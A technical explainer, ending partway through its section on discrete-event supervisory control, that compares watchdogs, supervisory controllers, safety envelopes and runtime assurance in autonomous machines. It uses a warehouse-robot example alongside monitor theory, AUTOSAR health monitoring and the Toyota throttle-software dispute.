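# Watchdogs, supervisory controllers, safety envelopes and runtime assurance in autonomous systems: what each one checks

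## What each safeguard is asked to check

Self-driving cars, warehouse robots, drones and spacecraft carry safeguards that work while the machine is operating. Engineers add them because they cannot test or prove in advance everything a complicated controller will do, especially one produced by machine learning. Four kinds are common. A watchdog is a timer or monitor that raises a fault when a component fails to report on time. A supervisory controller selects the operating mode, such as travelling, loading or stopped. A safety envelope is the stated boundary of the states and commands the designers allow. Runtime assurance (RTA) checks the main controller's commands during operation and replaces or corrects any that would take the machine across that boundary.

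The four are easy to confuse, partly because a watchdog fault, a change of mode and a runtime assurance intervention can all make the machine brake. But they rely on different evidence. For example, a robot can meet every deadline its watchdog sets and still drive into a wall.

### A warehouse robot and its control loop

For example, a warehouse robot might carry pallets at up to 2 m/s and brake at 2 m/s². From full speed, it takes v/a = 1 second to stop and travels v²/(2a) = 1 metre while braking. Its learned planner, a neural network whose behaviour nobody has verified, picks the path and speed.

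The robot repeats the same cycle many times a second. Laser scanners, cameras and wheel sensors take measurements. Perception software turns these into a state estimate, which covers the robot's position, its speed and nearby obstacles. The planner uses the estimate to propose a motion, and a lower-level controller converts that motion into commands for the motors and brakes. The robot moves, and the sensors measure the result.

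The watchdog sits beside this loop. The planner sends it a heartbeat, a short message at a fixed rate (say ten times a second), and each heartbeat restarts its timer. The watchdog does not receive the plan. The supervisory controller sits above the loop. It receives events such as "pallet loaded" or "battery low" and determines whether the planner may drive, and in which mode.

Runtime assurance sits in the control loop between the planner and the motors. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a function that takes the current state x and the desired command u_des and returns the command u_act that goes to the machine. The function must keep the state within the safety constraints, and should keep u_act as close to u_des as those constraints allow. Most of the time the two commands are equal, and the robot does what the planner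 proposed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a separation of capability from authority, in which the learned controller supplies the performance but can move the machine only if the runtime assurance allows it.

The safety envelope is a set of limits and has no place on the line. For this robot, it could be two entries in a configuration file: a top speed of 2 m/s and a rule that the distance to the nearest obstacle must exceed the braking distance.

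| Safeguard | Question | Evidence it reads | Usual response | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog | Did the component report on time? | Heartbeats and a clock | Raise a fault, which may lead to a restart or a stop | A planner that reports on time and steers at a person |
| Supervisory controller | Which mode should the robot be in, and which events may happen now? | Events, fault flags, the current mode | Change the mode or forbid an event | A dangerous command within the correct mode |
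| Safety envelope | Which states and commands do the designers allow? | None of its own | None until something enforces it | A hazard that nobody wrote into the limits |
| Runtime assurance | After this command, can the robot still keep within the envelope? | State estimate, proposed command, a model of the robot's motion | Pass, correct or replace the command | An obstacle missing from the state estimate |

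As an example of the entry at the bottom right, suppose the robot's laser scans 20 cm above the floor, and someone has parked a forklift with its forks resting on the ground. The nearest object in the scan is a shelf 6 m away. The runtime assurance compares 6 m with the 1 m braking distance and passes the planner's command, and the robot hits the forks. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that traditional safety monitors watch the system's decisions but often assume the state estimate is correct.

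Hobbs and colleagues recommend monitoring the inputs to runtime assurance for missing heartbeats and for data outside a reasonable range. These checks help, but neither would have caught the problem with the forks, because the scanner was running and 6 m is a reasonable distance.

### The limit, its enforcer and the question of fit

Ferreira and colleagues show how engineers derive a limit from a hazard analysis. The analysis yields an objective in ordinary language, such as "the robot platform must not collide with a human". Engineers then turn it into a requirement that a machine can evaluate, here by comparing the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that the laser senses. For the warehouse robot at full speed, the requirement is "distance greater than 1 m". This inequality is a specification and does not stop the robot by itself.

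Evaluating the inequality on every cycle doesn't stop unsafe behaviour either. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, note that a plain monitor can notify an operator of a fault but cannot intervene. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, make the same distinction between runtime verification and runtime enforcement, which modifies unsafe behaviour during execution. Runtime assurance is a form of runtime enforcement, and it enforces the envelope.

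Some designs also separate the check from its threshold in the code. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) builds a monitor for robots that work next to people, writes its logic in the proof language Lean, and proves that logic correct by machine. The safety thresholds come from a separate configuration, so the same monitor can serve different robots. The proof therefore covers the comparison but not the choice of threshold. *Safe-ROS* (2025), in which a formally verified safety system oversees an unverified inspection robot for nuclear sites, acknowledges a similar gap, since a full safety argument also has to define the safe states, the recovery procedures and the tolerance to faults.

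The warehouse robot shows how much the number matters. Suppose spilled oil reduces its braking deceleration to 0.5 m/s². The true braking distance is now 4/(2 × 0.5) = 4 m, but the envelope still uses 1 m. The runtime assurance brakes when the obstacle is 1 m away, as specified, and the robot reaches the obstacle at √(4 − 2 × 0.5 × 1) ≈ 1.7 m/s. No component has malfunctioned, since the heartbeats arrived, the mode was right and the enforcer enforced its limit, but that limit was too short for the oily floor.

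What was missing here is contextual safety, which means that an action is safe in the actual situation, including facts that the fixed limits do not represent. Hobbs and colleagues separate verification ("Did we build the system right?") from validation ("Did we build the right system?"). Contextual safety is close to the validation question, but it comes up again at every moment of operation.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter rolls the wings level and pulls up when the projected recovery path would meet the terrain. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn and was diving toward the ground. Its requirements forbid the manoeuvre during landings, when the aircraft approaches the ground on purpose, and during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up beside a tanker could cause a mid-air collision.

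Contextual safety can be treated as a larger safety envelope when someone has foreseen the relevant facts and a sensor can measure them. The designers of the F-16 system foresaw landings and wrote them into the requirements, and the warehouse could add a floor-friction sensor. A larger envelope doesn't help with facts that nobody foresaw or that no sensor can measure. Even a foreseen condition can be hard to establish on the spot. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of learned components, observes that runtime monitors usually report only "violated" or "not violated", although it may be uncertain whether the system is in rain or at night.

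Contextual safety is therefore a question of whether the specification fits, and the table needs no fifth row for it. Engineers can build components that try to answer that question. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) proposes a monitoring layer that checks both "action safety", such as joint limits and collision margins, and "decision safety", which includes whether a plan is appropriate in its context. But such an evaluator is another monitor with its own evidence and blind spots, and the same question of fit applies to its criteria.

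### Two meanings of "liveness"

Engineers and logicians mean different things by "liveness", which causes confusion. Watchdogs check liveness in the engineers' sense, which means that a component is running and meeting its deadlines, whatever the quality of its output.

The logical sense of safety goes back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Lamport's example of safety is a process that never puts a message into a full buffer, and the example of liveness is a program that terminates if its input is correct. In a later note on the paper, Lamport says he took both words from Petri nets, a graphical model of concurrent processes, where they have different formal meanings.

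Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states σ, and a property P as a set of such runs. Write σᵢ for the first i states of σ, α for any finite partial run, and β for an infinite continuation. Then:

- P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢβ lies outside P for every β.
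- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is some β such that αβ lies in P.

A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing afterwards can repair it. "The robot never touches a person" is a safety property, and the first contact violates it. A liveness property has no such moment, because the required event may still happen. For example, "the robot eventually delivers the pallet" is a liveness property, since a robot that has stood still for three hours could still deliver it.

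Most real requirements combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, their proof takes the smallest safety property that contains P, then intersects it with a liveness property that excludes any behavior the safety property allows but P does not. In "deliver the pallet without touching anyone", delivering the pallet is the liveness part and not touching anyone is the safety part. The split matters because a run-time monitor can check only the safety part.

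### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce by observing a program's steps and terminating the program when its next step would break the rule. The monitor has no access to the program's future steps, its text, or other runs it might have made. From these limits, Schneider derived three conditions that an enforceable rule must meet.

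1. The rule must judge each run by itself. A ban on leaking information fails here, because whether a value leaks depends on what the output would have been in other runs.
2. If a partial run counts as a violation, every continuation of it must count as one too. The monitor cannot wait for the program to redeem itself, since the program might end right there.
3. Every violating run must become recognisable as one after finitely many steps.

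Together these conditions describe safety properties, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only those. It can't enforce the requirement that the robot "eventually delivers the pallet", because there is never a moment when that requirement has failed, and halting the robot would guarantee that it fails.

A monitor's verdicts show the same asymmetry. Abate and colleagues use monitors that return true, false or inconclusive. For a rule of the form "always a", their monitor never returns true. It returns inconclusive as long as the rule holds and false once a violation occurs. A steady green light on a collision monitor therefore means "no violation so far" and, however long it stays on, doesn't guarantee that the rest of the trip will be free of violations.

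Schneider's result implies that when several such monitors run together, they enforce the conjunction of their rules. A robot whose monitors check only deadlines and clearances is not protected from a hazard that neither rule covers, however many monitors are running. The result also implies that enforcing a stricter rule enforces any looser rule it implies, but may forbid harmless runs too. For example, a rule that keeps a robot in its charging dock prevents it from driving into people, but also prevents it from making safe trips.

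Schneider's monitors halt a program, but halting the software does not immediately stop a machine with momentum. If a robot moving at 2 m/s needs 1 m to stop and its software halts 0.8 m from a wall, it will still hit the wall. Abate and colleagues raise this problem for physical systems in general, where a monitor may recognise a coming violation too late for any command to prevent it. Runtime assurance therefore has to check whether the robot can still stop (in control theory, whether it is in the safe set) and have a braking command ready to substitute.

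The theorem still holds for a monitor that only replaces unacceptable steps with acceptable ones, because Schneider treats such replacement as not materially different from termination. More powerful monitors, called edit automata, can also hold actions back and insert them later. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the analysis to software agents that call tools.

It is less clear how the theorem applies to runtime assurance that uses a model of the robot's motion to look ahead. Schneider excluded mechanisms with information about possible future runs, and left open how much power that information would add. Abate and colleagues still restrict their look-ahead design to safety properties, reasoning that guaranteeing a liveness property appears to be essentially the same task as designing the controller. That seems right for the warehouse, because a safeguard that could guarantee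 delivery would have to be able to make the delivery itself, which would make the learned planner unnecessary.

### Turning "eventually" into "within T"

A watchdog can check whether a component is alive, even if monitors enforce only safety properties, because it sets a deadline. "The planner will eventually report" is a liveness property, and no finite silence can refute it. With a deadline, the requirement becomes "the planner is never silent for longer than T", which is a safety property in the logicians' sense, although engineers call it component liveness. If T = 0.3 s, a silence of 0.31 s is a violation whatever the planner sends afterwards. Schneider treats access to a shared resource the same way, replacing "nobody waits forever" with a maximum waiting time, so that any violation occurs at a definite moment.

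A drawback of the conversion is that a planner that reports after 0.35 s now counts as faulty, even though it would have satisfied the original requirement. Choosing T well is a separate design problem.

A monitor can detect a missed deadline but cannot prevent one. Schneider noticed that a monitor can enforce a limit on execution steps, because halting the program also stops the count, but not a limit in seconds, because the clock keeps running. In 2012, Basin, Jugé and colleagues added this distinction to the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock.

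A rule may forbid logins for at least 3 time units after a failure, or require a delivery within 3 time units after every request. Both rules are safety properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense, but a monitor can enforce only the login rule, because it can refuse a login but cannot stop the clock from passing the delivery deadline.

No watchdog can enforce the rule "the planner reports within 0.3 s", which has the same form as the delivery rule. A watchdog wired to a cut-off can enforce a related rule, "after 0.3 s of silence, no further planner command reaches the motors", which has the same form as the login rule. Something else must then apply the brakes, because a robot moving at 2 m/s keeps rolling when it stops receiving commands.

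### One device under many names

Names for these safeguards vary between fields, and sometimes within one paper. Ferreira and colleagues list safety kernel, safety manager, safety bag and emergency layer as terms for what they call a safety monitor. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a safety monitor architecture, common in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, in which "guards" check a component's outputs for anomalies. The word "kernel" has a history in computer security, and Schneider credits John Rushby with the case for using security kernels in safety-critical systems. "Guardrail" is a common term for safeguards on software agents, and its use has spread to robots. Hobbs and colleagues list many other names for runtime assurance, including active safety, sandboxing and emergency braking, and elsewhere they use "checker" when they ask who checks the checker.

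"Watchdog" and "supervisor" are the most confusing terms because each is used for different kinds of safeguard. Hobbs and colleagues describe one form of runtime assurance as having "a *monitor* or watchdog" that looks for imminent violations of safety constraints. This watchdog reads the state of the vehicle, so it belongs in the bottom row of the table and has little in common with a heartbeat timer. In *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a "safety supervisor" is a supervisory controller for a welding cell that a robot shares with a human operator. It responds to discrete events, as a mode-selecting supervisor would, but it is meant to keep the probability of an accident below a stated bound. The name "safety monitor" in a data sheet or paper reveals little about what the component checks, so it is more useful to know which signals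 it reads and which commands it can block or replace.

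## Watchdogs and component liveness

A hardware watchdog is a counter that runs down toward zero unless software keeps setting it back. It is simple enough to keep working when the computer beside it has failed. Suppose the warehouse robot's planner now reports 20 times a second, and its watchdog allows 0.2 seconds of silence. The counter starts at 200 and loses one every millisecond:

1. After power-up, the watchdog stays off until the computer has booted. Otherwise it would expire before the software that restarts it had loaded, and the robot would reboot forever.
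2. Each tick of the clock takes one off the counter.
3. Each time the software writes to the watchdog, the counter goes back to 200. Engineers call this kicking the watchdog. With a kick every 50 milliseconds, the counter normally stays at 150 or above.
4. If the kicks stop, the counter reaches zero after 0.2 seconds and the watchdog raises a signal. The signal can reset the processor, put the motors in a safe state, or do one and then the other.

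The countdown needs a reliable clock. AUTOSAR's *Requirements on Health Monitoring* (2025), from a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that sets standards for vehicle software, describes a weakness of watchdogs that share the processor's clock. If that clock stops, the program and the countdown both stop, and no reset follows. Designers therefore often add an external watchdog. Some watchdogs use a capacitor instead of a digital clock. A current slowly charges the capacitor, each kick discharges it, and the watchdog sends its signal if the voltage passes a threshold.

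A plain countdown watchdog accepts kicks at any rate, so it misses a bug that traps the software in a short loop containing the kick. The loop keeps resetting the counter even though the real work has stopped. A windowed watchdog also treats an early kick as a fault. With a window of 30 to 200 milliseconds, it accepts the normal kick at 50 milliseconds and immediately detects a loop that kicks every 2 milliseconds.

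A question-and-answer watchdog is harder to satisfy by accident. It sends the software a random number, and the software must return the matching answer in time to get the next question. In AUTOSAR's version, the answer depends on the question and the current results of the software's own health checks.

To see why this helps, suppose the perception step adds 7 to the number, the planning step doubles the result, and the motor command step subtracts 5. If the watchdog sends the question 40, the correct answer is (40 + 7) × 2 − 5 = 89. If a bug skips planning, the answer is 42 and the watchdog raises a fault. But the watchdog doesn't detect when all three steps run on a camera image from ten seconds ago, because the answer is still 89.

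When the health checks find a serious fault, AUTOSAR also lets the monitoring software deliberately send the watchdog a wrong answer or an ill-timed kick to force a reset quickly.

### How long to wait

If the planner dies, the robot keeps carrying out its last command until the watchdog expires. At speed v, with timeout T and braking deceleration a, it needs a distance of

d = vT + v²/(2a)

to come to rest. At 2 m/s, with T = 0.2 s and a = 2 m/s², this is 0.4 m before detection and another 1 m of braking, or 1.4 m in total. If the planner dies 1.2 m from a wall and nothing else brakes the robot, it hits the wall at √(4 − 2 × 2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.9 m/s.

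In the worst case, the planner fails just after sending a heartbeat, and the robot travels 0.4 m before the watchdog detects the failure. If the planner fails just before the next heartbeat is due, the watchdog has already been counting for 0.05 s, and the robot travels only 0.3 m.

A shorter timeout reduces how far a robot travels after its planner fails, but it causes more false stops. Suppose one heartbeat in a million from a healthy planner arrives too late. At 20 heartbeats a second, this causes a false stop on average every 1/(20 × 10⁻⁶) = 50,000 seconds, or about every 14 hours. That may be tolerable for one robot, but a warehouse with 100 of them would have a false stop about every 8 minutes. For one robot to average at most one false stop per year of continuous running, no more than about one heartbeat in 600 million could arrive late.

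How much a longer timeout helps depends on why heartbeats are late. If the chance of a late heartbeat falls tenfold with every extra 20 milliseconds, raising the timeout from 0.2 s to 0.24 s adds 8 cm of travel before the stop and lengthens the interval between false stops from 14 hours to 58 days. But long delays often come from occasional events such as a congested network, and the chance can then fall much more slowly. If it falls in inverse proportion to the square of the timeout, doubling the timeout to 0.4 s adds 40 cm and lengthens the interval to only 56 hours. Engineers need measurements of the rare long delays to tell which case applies, and an afternoon's test will record few of them.

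The watchdog could also wait for two late heartbeats in a row before stopping the robot. If the delays were independent, the chance of this would be one in a trillion, and a false stop would happen about once every 1,600 years. I would not trust this figure for any real robot, since an overloaded processor that delays one heartbeat will probably delay the next.

 A single stall in the operating system can hold up a dozen heartbeats at once.

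### A silent component and a slow one

Even a well-chosen timeout can't prove that a component has failed. Suppose the robot's planner crashes right after a heartbeat in one run, while in another the planner is fine but an overloaded network delays its next message by 0.21 seconds. For the first 0.2 seconds the watchdog receives nothing in either run, so it must report the same status in both, and that status is wrong in one of them. A longer timeout doesn't solve this if the network can delay a message even longer.

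Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg built a theory around this problem in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996). They studied asynchronous systems, which have no upper limit on how long a message or a computing step may take. Their failure detector is a module that lists the processes it currently suspects of having crashed. It can make mistakes, and it can take a process off the list again. They grade detectors on two properties:

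- **Completeness** is about crashed processes. In its strong form, every working process eventually suspects every crashed process, and goes on suspecting it forever.
- **Accuracy** is about working processes. In its strong form, nobody suspects a process before it crashes. A weaker form, eventual strong accuracy, allows false suspicions as long as they stop at some point.

A failure detector can easily achieve completeness alone by always suspecting every process, or accuracy alone by never suspecting any. Heartbeats with a fixed timeout give completeness because a crashed process stops sending them, but they can't guarantee accuracy in an asynchronous system.

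Without a failure detector, no algorithm can guarantee that a group of asynchronous computers will agree on a value if even one of them may crash. Chandra and Toueg showed that they can agree using a detector that makes mistakes, as long as it is complete and eventually accurate and a majority of the computers keep working.

Such a detector is possible if delays have a limit, even an unknown one. Whenever a heartbeat arrives from a suspected process, the detector stops suspecting it and lengthens its timeout. After enough mistakes, the timeout exceeds the limit and the false suspicions end. This works well for servers, but a robot can't keep lengthening its timeout. If each false alarm added 0.1 s, ten of them would raise the timeout to 1.2 s, and the robot would travel 2.4 m before the watchdog detected a real crash.

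Vehicle engineers instead try to guarantee that delays stay within a known limit. If heartbeats always arrive within 0.15 s of each other, a timeout of 0.2 s never causes a false alarm. *Overview of Functional Safety Measures in AUTOSAR* (AUTOSAR, 2020) lists what determines whether a task meets its deadline: its own running time, the time it waits while lower-priority tasks hold something it needs, and how often tasks and interrupts arrive. A task may therefore be late because of another task. For this reason, AUTOSAR's operating system limits how long each task may run, how long it may hold a shared resource and how often it may start.

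### Kicks without work

A watchdog can also fail in the opposite way, by not firing after the work has stopped. It detects only missing kicks, so what it can show depends on which code sends them.

Suppose the planner program runs two threads side by side, one computing paths and the other sending heartbeats. If the path thread waits forever for a locked resource, the heartbeats continue on schedule and the robot keeps following its last path. Moving the heartbeat to the end of the path calculation fixes this, because the planner then has to finish a path before it can send a heartbeat.

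When several tasks share one watchdog, a kick has to indicate that all of them are running. A common design gives each task a flag, which the task sets when it finishes a cycle. A monitoring routine kicks the watchdog only if every flag is set, then clears them all, so the kicks stop if any task dies.

Neither change helps if the planner finishes every cycle using a frozen laser scan. The planner is live in the engineers' sense, but its data health is bad, and the watchdog can't detect this because it has no access to the scan.

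### Alive, deadline and logical supervision

AUTOSAR's *Specification of Health Monitoring* (2024) defines three finer checks on running software. All three use checkpoints, which are places where the code reports that execution has reached that point.

**Alive supervision** is for tasks that repeat. The engineer sets a reference period, an expected number of reports N, a lower margin m₁, an upper margin m₂ and a tolerance F. At the end of each period, the monitor tests whether

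N − m₁ ≤ count ≤ N + m₂

A count outside this range adds one to a tally of failed periods, and a count inside it subtracts one, to a minimum of zero. The supervision expires when the tally exceeds F.

For the robot's planner, the period could be 0.2 s, with N = 4, both margins at 1 and F = 1. These settings detect a stopped planner more slowly than the simple countdown. If the planner stops just after its third heartbeat in a period, that period still passes. The next two periods fail, and the supervision expires up to 0.5 s after the planner stopped, when the robot has travelled 1 m. The tally can also miss a repeated failure. If the planner alternates between 0.2 s of normal heartbeats and 0.2 s of silence, in step with the periods, the tally alternates between 0 and 1 and never exceeds F.

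**Deadline supervision** measures the time between two checkpoints, such as "scan received" and "path ready", and compares it with a minimum and a maximum. An early result can indicate a fault just as a late one can. For example, a planner that needs at least 10 milliseconds but finishes in 1 has probably skipped something. The monitor also reports an error if the start checkpoint occurs twice without the end checkpoint in between.

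The version that AUTOSAR described in 2020 ran its check only when the end checkpoint arrived, so it caught a step that finished late but missed one that never finished. The 2024 specification also raises an error as soon as the maximum time has passed.

**Logical supervision** checks the order of the steps. The engineer draws a graph of the checkpoints, with an arrow for each allowed transition. The robot's graph might run from "scan received" to "obstacles updated", "path ready" and "command sent". A run must begin at an initial checkpoint, and each new report must follow an arrow from the last one. If the program jumps from "scan received" to "path ready", the result becomes incorrect and stays incorrect even if the later steps are in order.

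| Supervision | What it measures | Fault it catches | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | Reports per period | A repeating task that has stopped, or runs too often or too rarely | A task that runs at the right rate and skips half its work |
| Deadline | Time between two checkpoints | A step that is too slow, too fast or never ends | Steps in the wrong order, if each takes the right time |
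| Logical | Order of checkpoints | A skipped or misplaced step | A program that stops between checkpoints and reports nothing more |

How much these checks catch depends on where engineers put the checkpoints. According to AUTOSAR, a monitor with only one checkpoint can detect only whether the application, or some part of it, is running cyclically and on time. A checkpoint at every branch would also reveal errors in the program's path, but would make the configuration large and complicated.

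The checks also depend on the operating mode, because engineers can set different supervisions for startup, normal running and shutdown. If a mode has no supervisions, none can expire, so the software may keep kicking the hardware watchdog whether or not the applications are working.

The monitor can fail too. Eclipse S-CORE's *Health Monitor*, part of an open-source vehicle platform, offers the same three supervisions, but a separate launch manager watches it with alive supervision only, so a monitor that reported on time but misjudged the order of checkpoints would go undetected.

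None of the three supervisions examines whether the path is any good, unlike some of the neural-network performance monitors that researchers also call watchdogs.

### The dispute over Toyota's throttle software

A well-known dispute about a watchdog concerns a 2005 Toyota Camry that crashed in 2007, killing Barbara Schwarz and seriously injuring the driver, Jean Bookout. In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable and awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family, according to an Associated Press report reproduced in *On the Toyota UA Case and Liability* (Bagnara, 2021).

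The US government had already investigated unintended acceleration in Toyotas. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, brought in NASA engineers to study the electronic throttle control. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes how they analysed the source code with automated tools, modelled the software and tested vehicles for electromagnetic interference. When the results came out in February 2011, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood said there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas", as Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013) recounts.

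Michael Barr, an embedded-software engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, argued that NASA's scientists could not rule out a systematic software malfunction. His team spent about 18 months examining Toyota's source code in a secure room. His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, describe 24 tasks on the main processor, all of which should always be running. His main criticism of the watchdog was that its kicks came from a timer interrupt, a hardware signal that makes the processor pause its current work and run a short routine. The interrupt can keep firing after a task has died, so the kicks were weak evidence that the tasks were still running.

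The slides list what happened when each task died. In 15 of the 24 cases, no safeguard detected the death in at least one vehicle test. Only one death led to a watchdog reset. The other eight led to a stall or a throttle cut through some other mechanism, and in four of these the driver first had to move a pedal. The count of 15 probably overstates the danger, since eight of those tasks each controlled the spark in a single cylinder, and losing one would more likely make the engine run roughly than race.

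The most important task failure was the death of "Task X", whose real name the court kept secret. Barr called it the "kitchen-sink" task because it did so much, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013). It turned the position of the accelerator pedal into a throttle command, ran the cruise control and contained all five of the main processor's fail-safe modes. A separate task drove the throttle motor. If Task X died, the motor task kept carrying out the last command, whatever the driver did with the accelerator. In one test, with the cruise control set to 68 mph, the car passed 90 mph and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

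Task X's liveness also affected how long a data fault could last. According to Barr, the throttle command had no protection against memory corruption, and a corrupted value looked just like a driver pressing the accelerator. While Task X was running, it recalculated the command every 8 milliseconds and would soon replace a bad value, but if the task died, the bad value could remain.

Barr's explanation of the crash is harder to establish. A second processor ran a "brake echo check", which compared the brake signal with the main processor's response. If Task X died and the driver then pressed the brake, the check would force the throttle to idle about 0.2 seconds later. Barr's account therefore works only if the driver was already touching the brake when the task died and didn't fully release it afterwards. Barr thought this plausible, because many people who pump the brakes never let the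 pedal all the way up. Toyota's expert presented the check as a designed fail-safe. Barr replied that a real fail-safe wouldn't depend on the driver acting first, or require a driver in an emergency to take a foot off the brake.

There was also no record of Task X dying in Bookout's car. Restarting the car erased such evidence, and Barr admitted he couldn't identify the specific defect with certainty. The case for a software cause rested on the stopping distance, a witness's account of the driver braking, and the absence of a trapped floor mat or a mechanical fault. The jury had to decide what was more likely than not, so its verdict doesn't establish that a task died.

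The criticism of the watchdog doesn't depend on what caused this crash. Barr's slides quote a page of NASA's report listing the conditions needed for a software fault to open the throttle undetected, including that the watchdog keeps getting serviced. If Barr's reading of the code is right, the Camry met that condition for most task deaths. Barr also said that NASA had worked from wrong information. NASA believed that the main processor's memory had error detection, but Barr found that it didn't. NASA also believed that one critical area of memory was at most 41% full, while Barr calculated 94%.

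### What happens after the timeout

A reset works well for a stationary computer such as an office server. It clears faults like a flipped bit in memory, and the server loses perhaps a minute of work. But if the warehouse robot takes 10 seconds to reboot and its motors keep following their last command, it travels 20 m before the reboot finishes.

A moving machine therefore usually needs to reach a safe state before it resets. A two-stage watchdog can arrange this. When the first timer expires after 0.2 s, it cuts off the planner's commands, applies the brakes and starts a second timer. The robot stops within 1 s, and the second timer resets the computer 0.5 s after that. The brakes must work without the computer, for instance by using springs that clamp them shut when the power fails. The delay also gives the software time to save a record of the fault, which would have been useful in the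 Toyota case.

AUTOSAR notes that a processor reset usually leaves the other hardware in the control unit as it was, so a motor driver chip could still hold an old command when the software restarts. AUTOSAR also allows milder responses than a reset. The monitor can signal the faulty component to run its own recovery, or shut down only the group of programs that contains it.

Resetting a computer while the vehicle is moving isn't always dangerous. Barr argued that the Camry's second processor should have reset the main one whenever the driver was braking and the throttle wasn't closing. He said that at speed the driver would notice little more than a brief drop in engine revolutions. That seems reasonable for an engine controller that restarts quickly in a car whose driver can still steer and brake. It would be a bad plan for the only computer steering a driverless car. The problem is worse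 for a drone, which can't brake to a halt and wait, so something else has to keep it flying while the main computer restarts.

### A timer that watches a link

Spacecraft carry a related safeguard, the command-loss timer, which restarts every time a command arrives from Earth. If it runs out, the onboard software acts as if the spacecraft can no longer receive commands reliably. It may then switch to a spare receiver, try other ways of restoring contact, or put the spacecraft in a safe configuration. Without such a timer, a broken receiver could end the mission, because no engineer can reach the spacecraft to reset it by hand.

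The timer checks the whole link, so it can expire when nothing is wrong with the spacecraft. The ground antenna may be down, or the operators may have sent nothing. The onboard software can't distinguish these cases from a dead receiver, which is the same problem Chandra and Toueg described.

Waiting usually does much less harm here than on the warehouse floor, because a spacecraft that is coasting normally can often go for days without instructions. If operators plan to send a command every three days and want to allow for one missed session, the timer has to run for more than six days. A remotely piloted drone could use the same mechanism with a timeout of a few seconds, and fly home or land when the timer expires. Any valid command restarts the timer in both systems. On the spacecraft, that includes a command that points the antenna away from Earth.

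## Supervisory controllers and operating modes

An expired timer shows that a component or link has gone silent. The right response depends on facts the timer doesn't track, such as whether the machine is moving, what it is carrying and whether an operator is available. The supervisory controller gathers these facts from fault reports (including missed heartbeats), task status and operator commands, then selects a mode that limits what the controllers below it may do.

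The warehouse robot could have four modes:

| Mode | The robot enters it when | What the planner may do | The robot leaves it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | All checks pass and the operator starts the shift | Drive at up to 2 m/s | Any fault report arrives |
| Slow | One of two laser scanners fails, or perception reports low confidence | Drive at up to 0.5 m/s | Both scanners work and confidence has stayed high for 10 s |
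| Stop | The planner's watchdog expires, or a brake test fails | Nothing | The operator resets it |
| Hand over | It has stopped and found no route for 60 s | Nothing, while the operator drives by remote control | The operator gives control back |

Slow mode is a form of degraded operation, in which a machine keeps working with less capability after a fault. At 0.5 m/s the robot stops in 0.5²/(2 × 2) ≈ 6 cm instead of 1 m, so it only needs to detect obstacles at short range, which one scanner might be able to do. Without this mode, every scanner fault would end the trip and leave a stationary robot in the way of other robots.

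Returning to a faster mode takes more care than leaving it. Suppose the robot slows down whenever its perception confidence falls below 0.80. If ten readings a second alternate between 0.79 and 0.81, the mode changes ten times a second. Designers can prevent this by requiring confidence to stay at a higher value, say 0.90 or above, for several seconds before the robot speeds up again. Even then, confidence alone is a poor reason to speed up. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a hazard analysis from Amazon Robotics, lists a case in which a robot starts moving again because its perception confidence has recovered, while a person is still standing 0.8 m away.

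The best fallback also depends on the stage of the task. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes a quadcopter whose supervisor ends the mission if a step before takeoff fails, such as uploading the flight path. If the quadcopter fails to follow the path in the air, the supervisor lands it. If the takeoff step reports a failure, the supervisor asks the operator, who can confirm that the quadcopter is airborne after all, or abort.

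That operator also does "supervisory control" in the sense common in research on human operators, where a person sets goals for the automation, monitors it and intervenes. Negri's design has both kinds of supervisor, with a human operator in the layer above the software. Software can change the mode within milliseconds, but only in situations its designers anticipated. If a person needs two seconds to notice a problem and react, a robot at full speed covers 4 m in the meantime, which is why the hand-over mode in the table begins with a robot that has already stopped.

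### Ramadge and Wonham's theory

Anyone can check a table of four modes by eye, but with dozens of events and several robots, it becomes hard to tell whether the rules conflict or whether any supervisor could enforce them. Ramadge and Wonham formulated these questions mathematically in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987). The idea was slow to gain acceptance. In *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recall an anonymous reviewer who wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". The third journal Ramadge and Wonham tried accepted the paper.

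The theory calls the system to be controlled the plant and models it as an automaton, with a set of states, a starting state, and a transition function that gives the next state for each event that can happen. The model records the order of events but not their timing. L is the set of all event sequences the plant can produce. The designer marks the states that represent a completed task.

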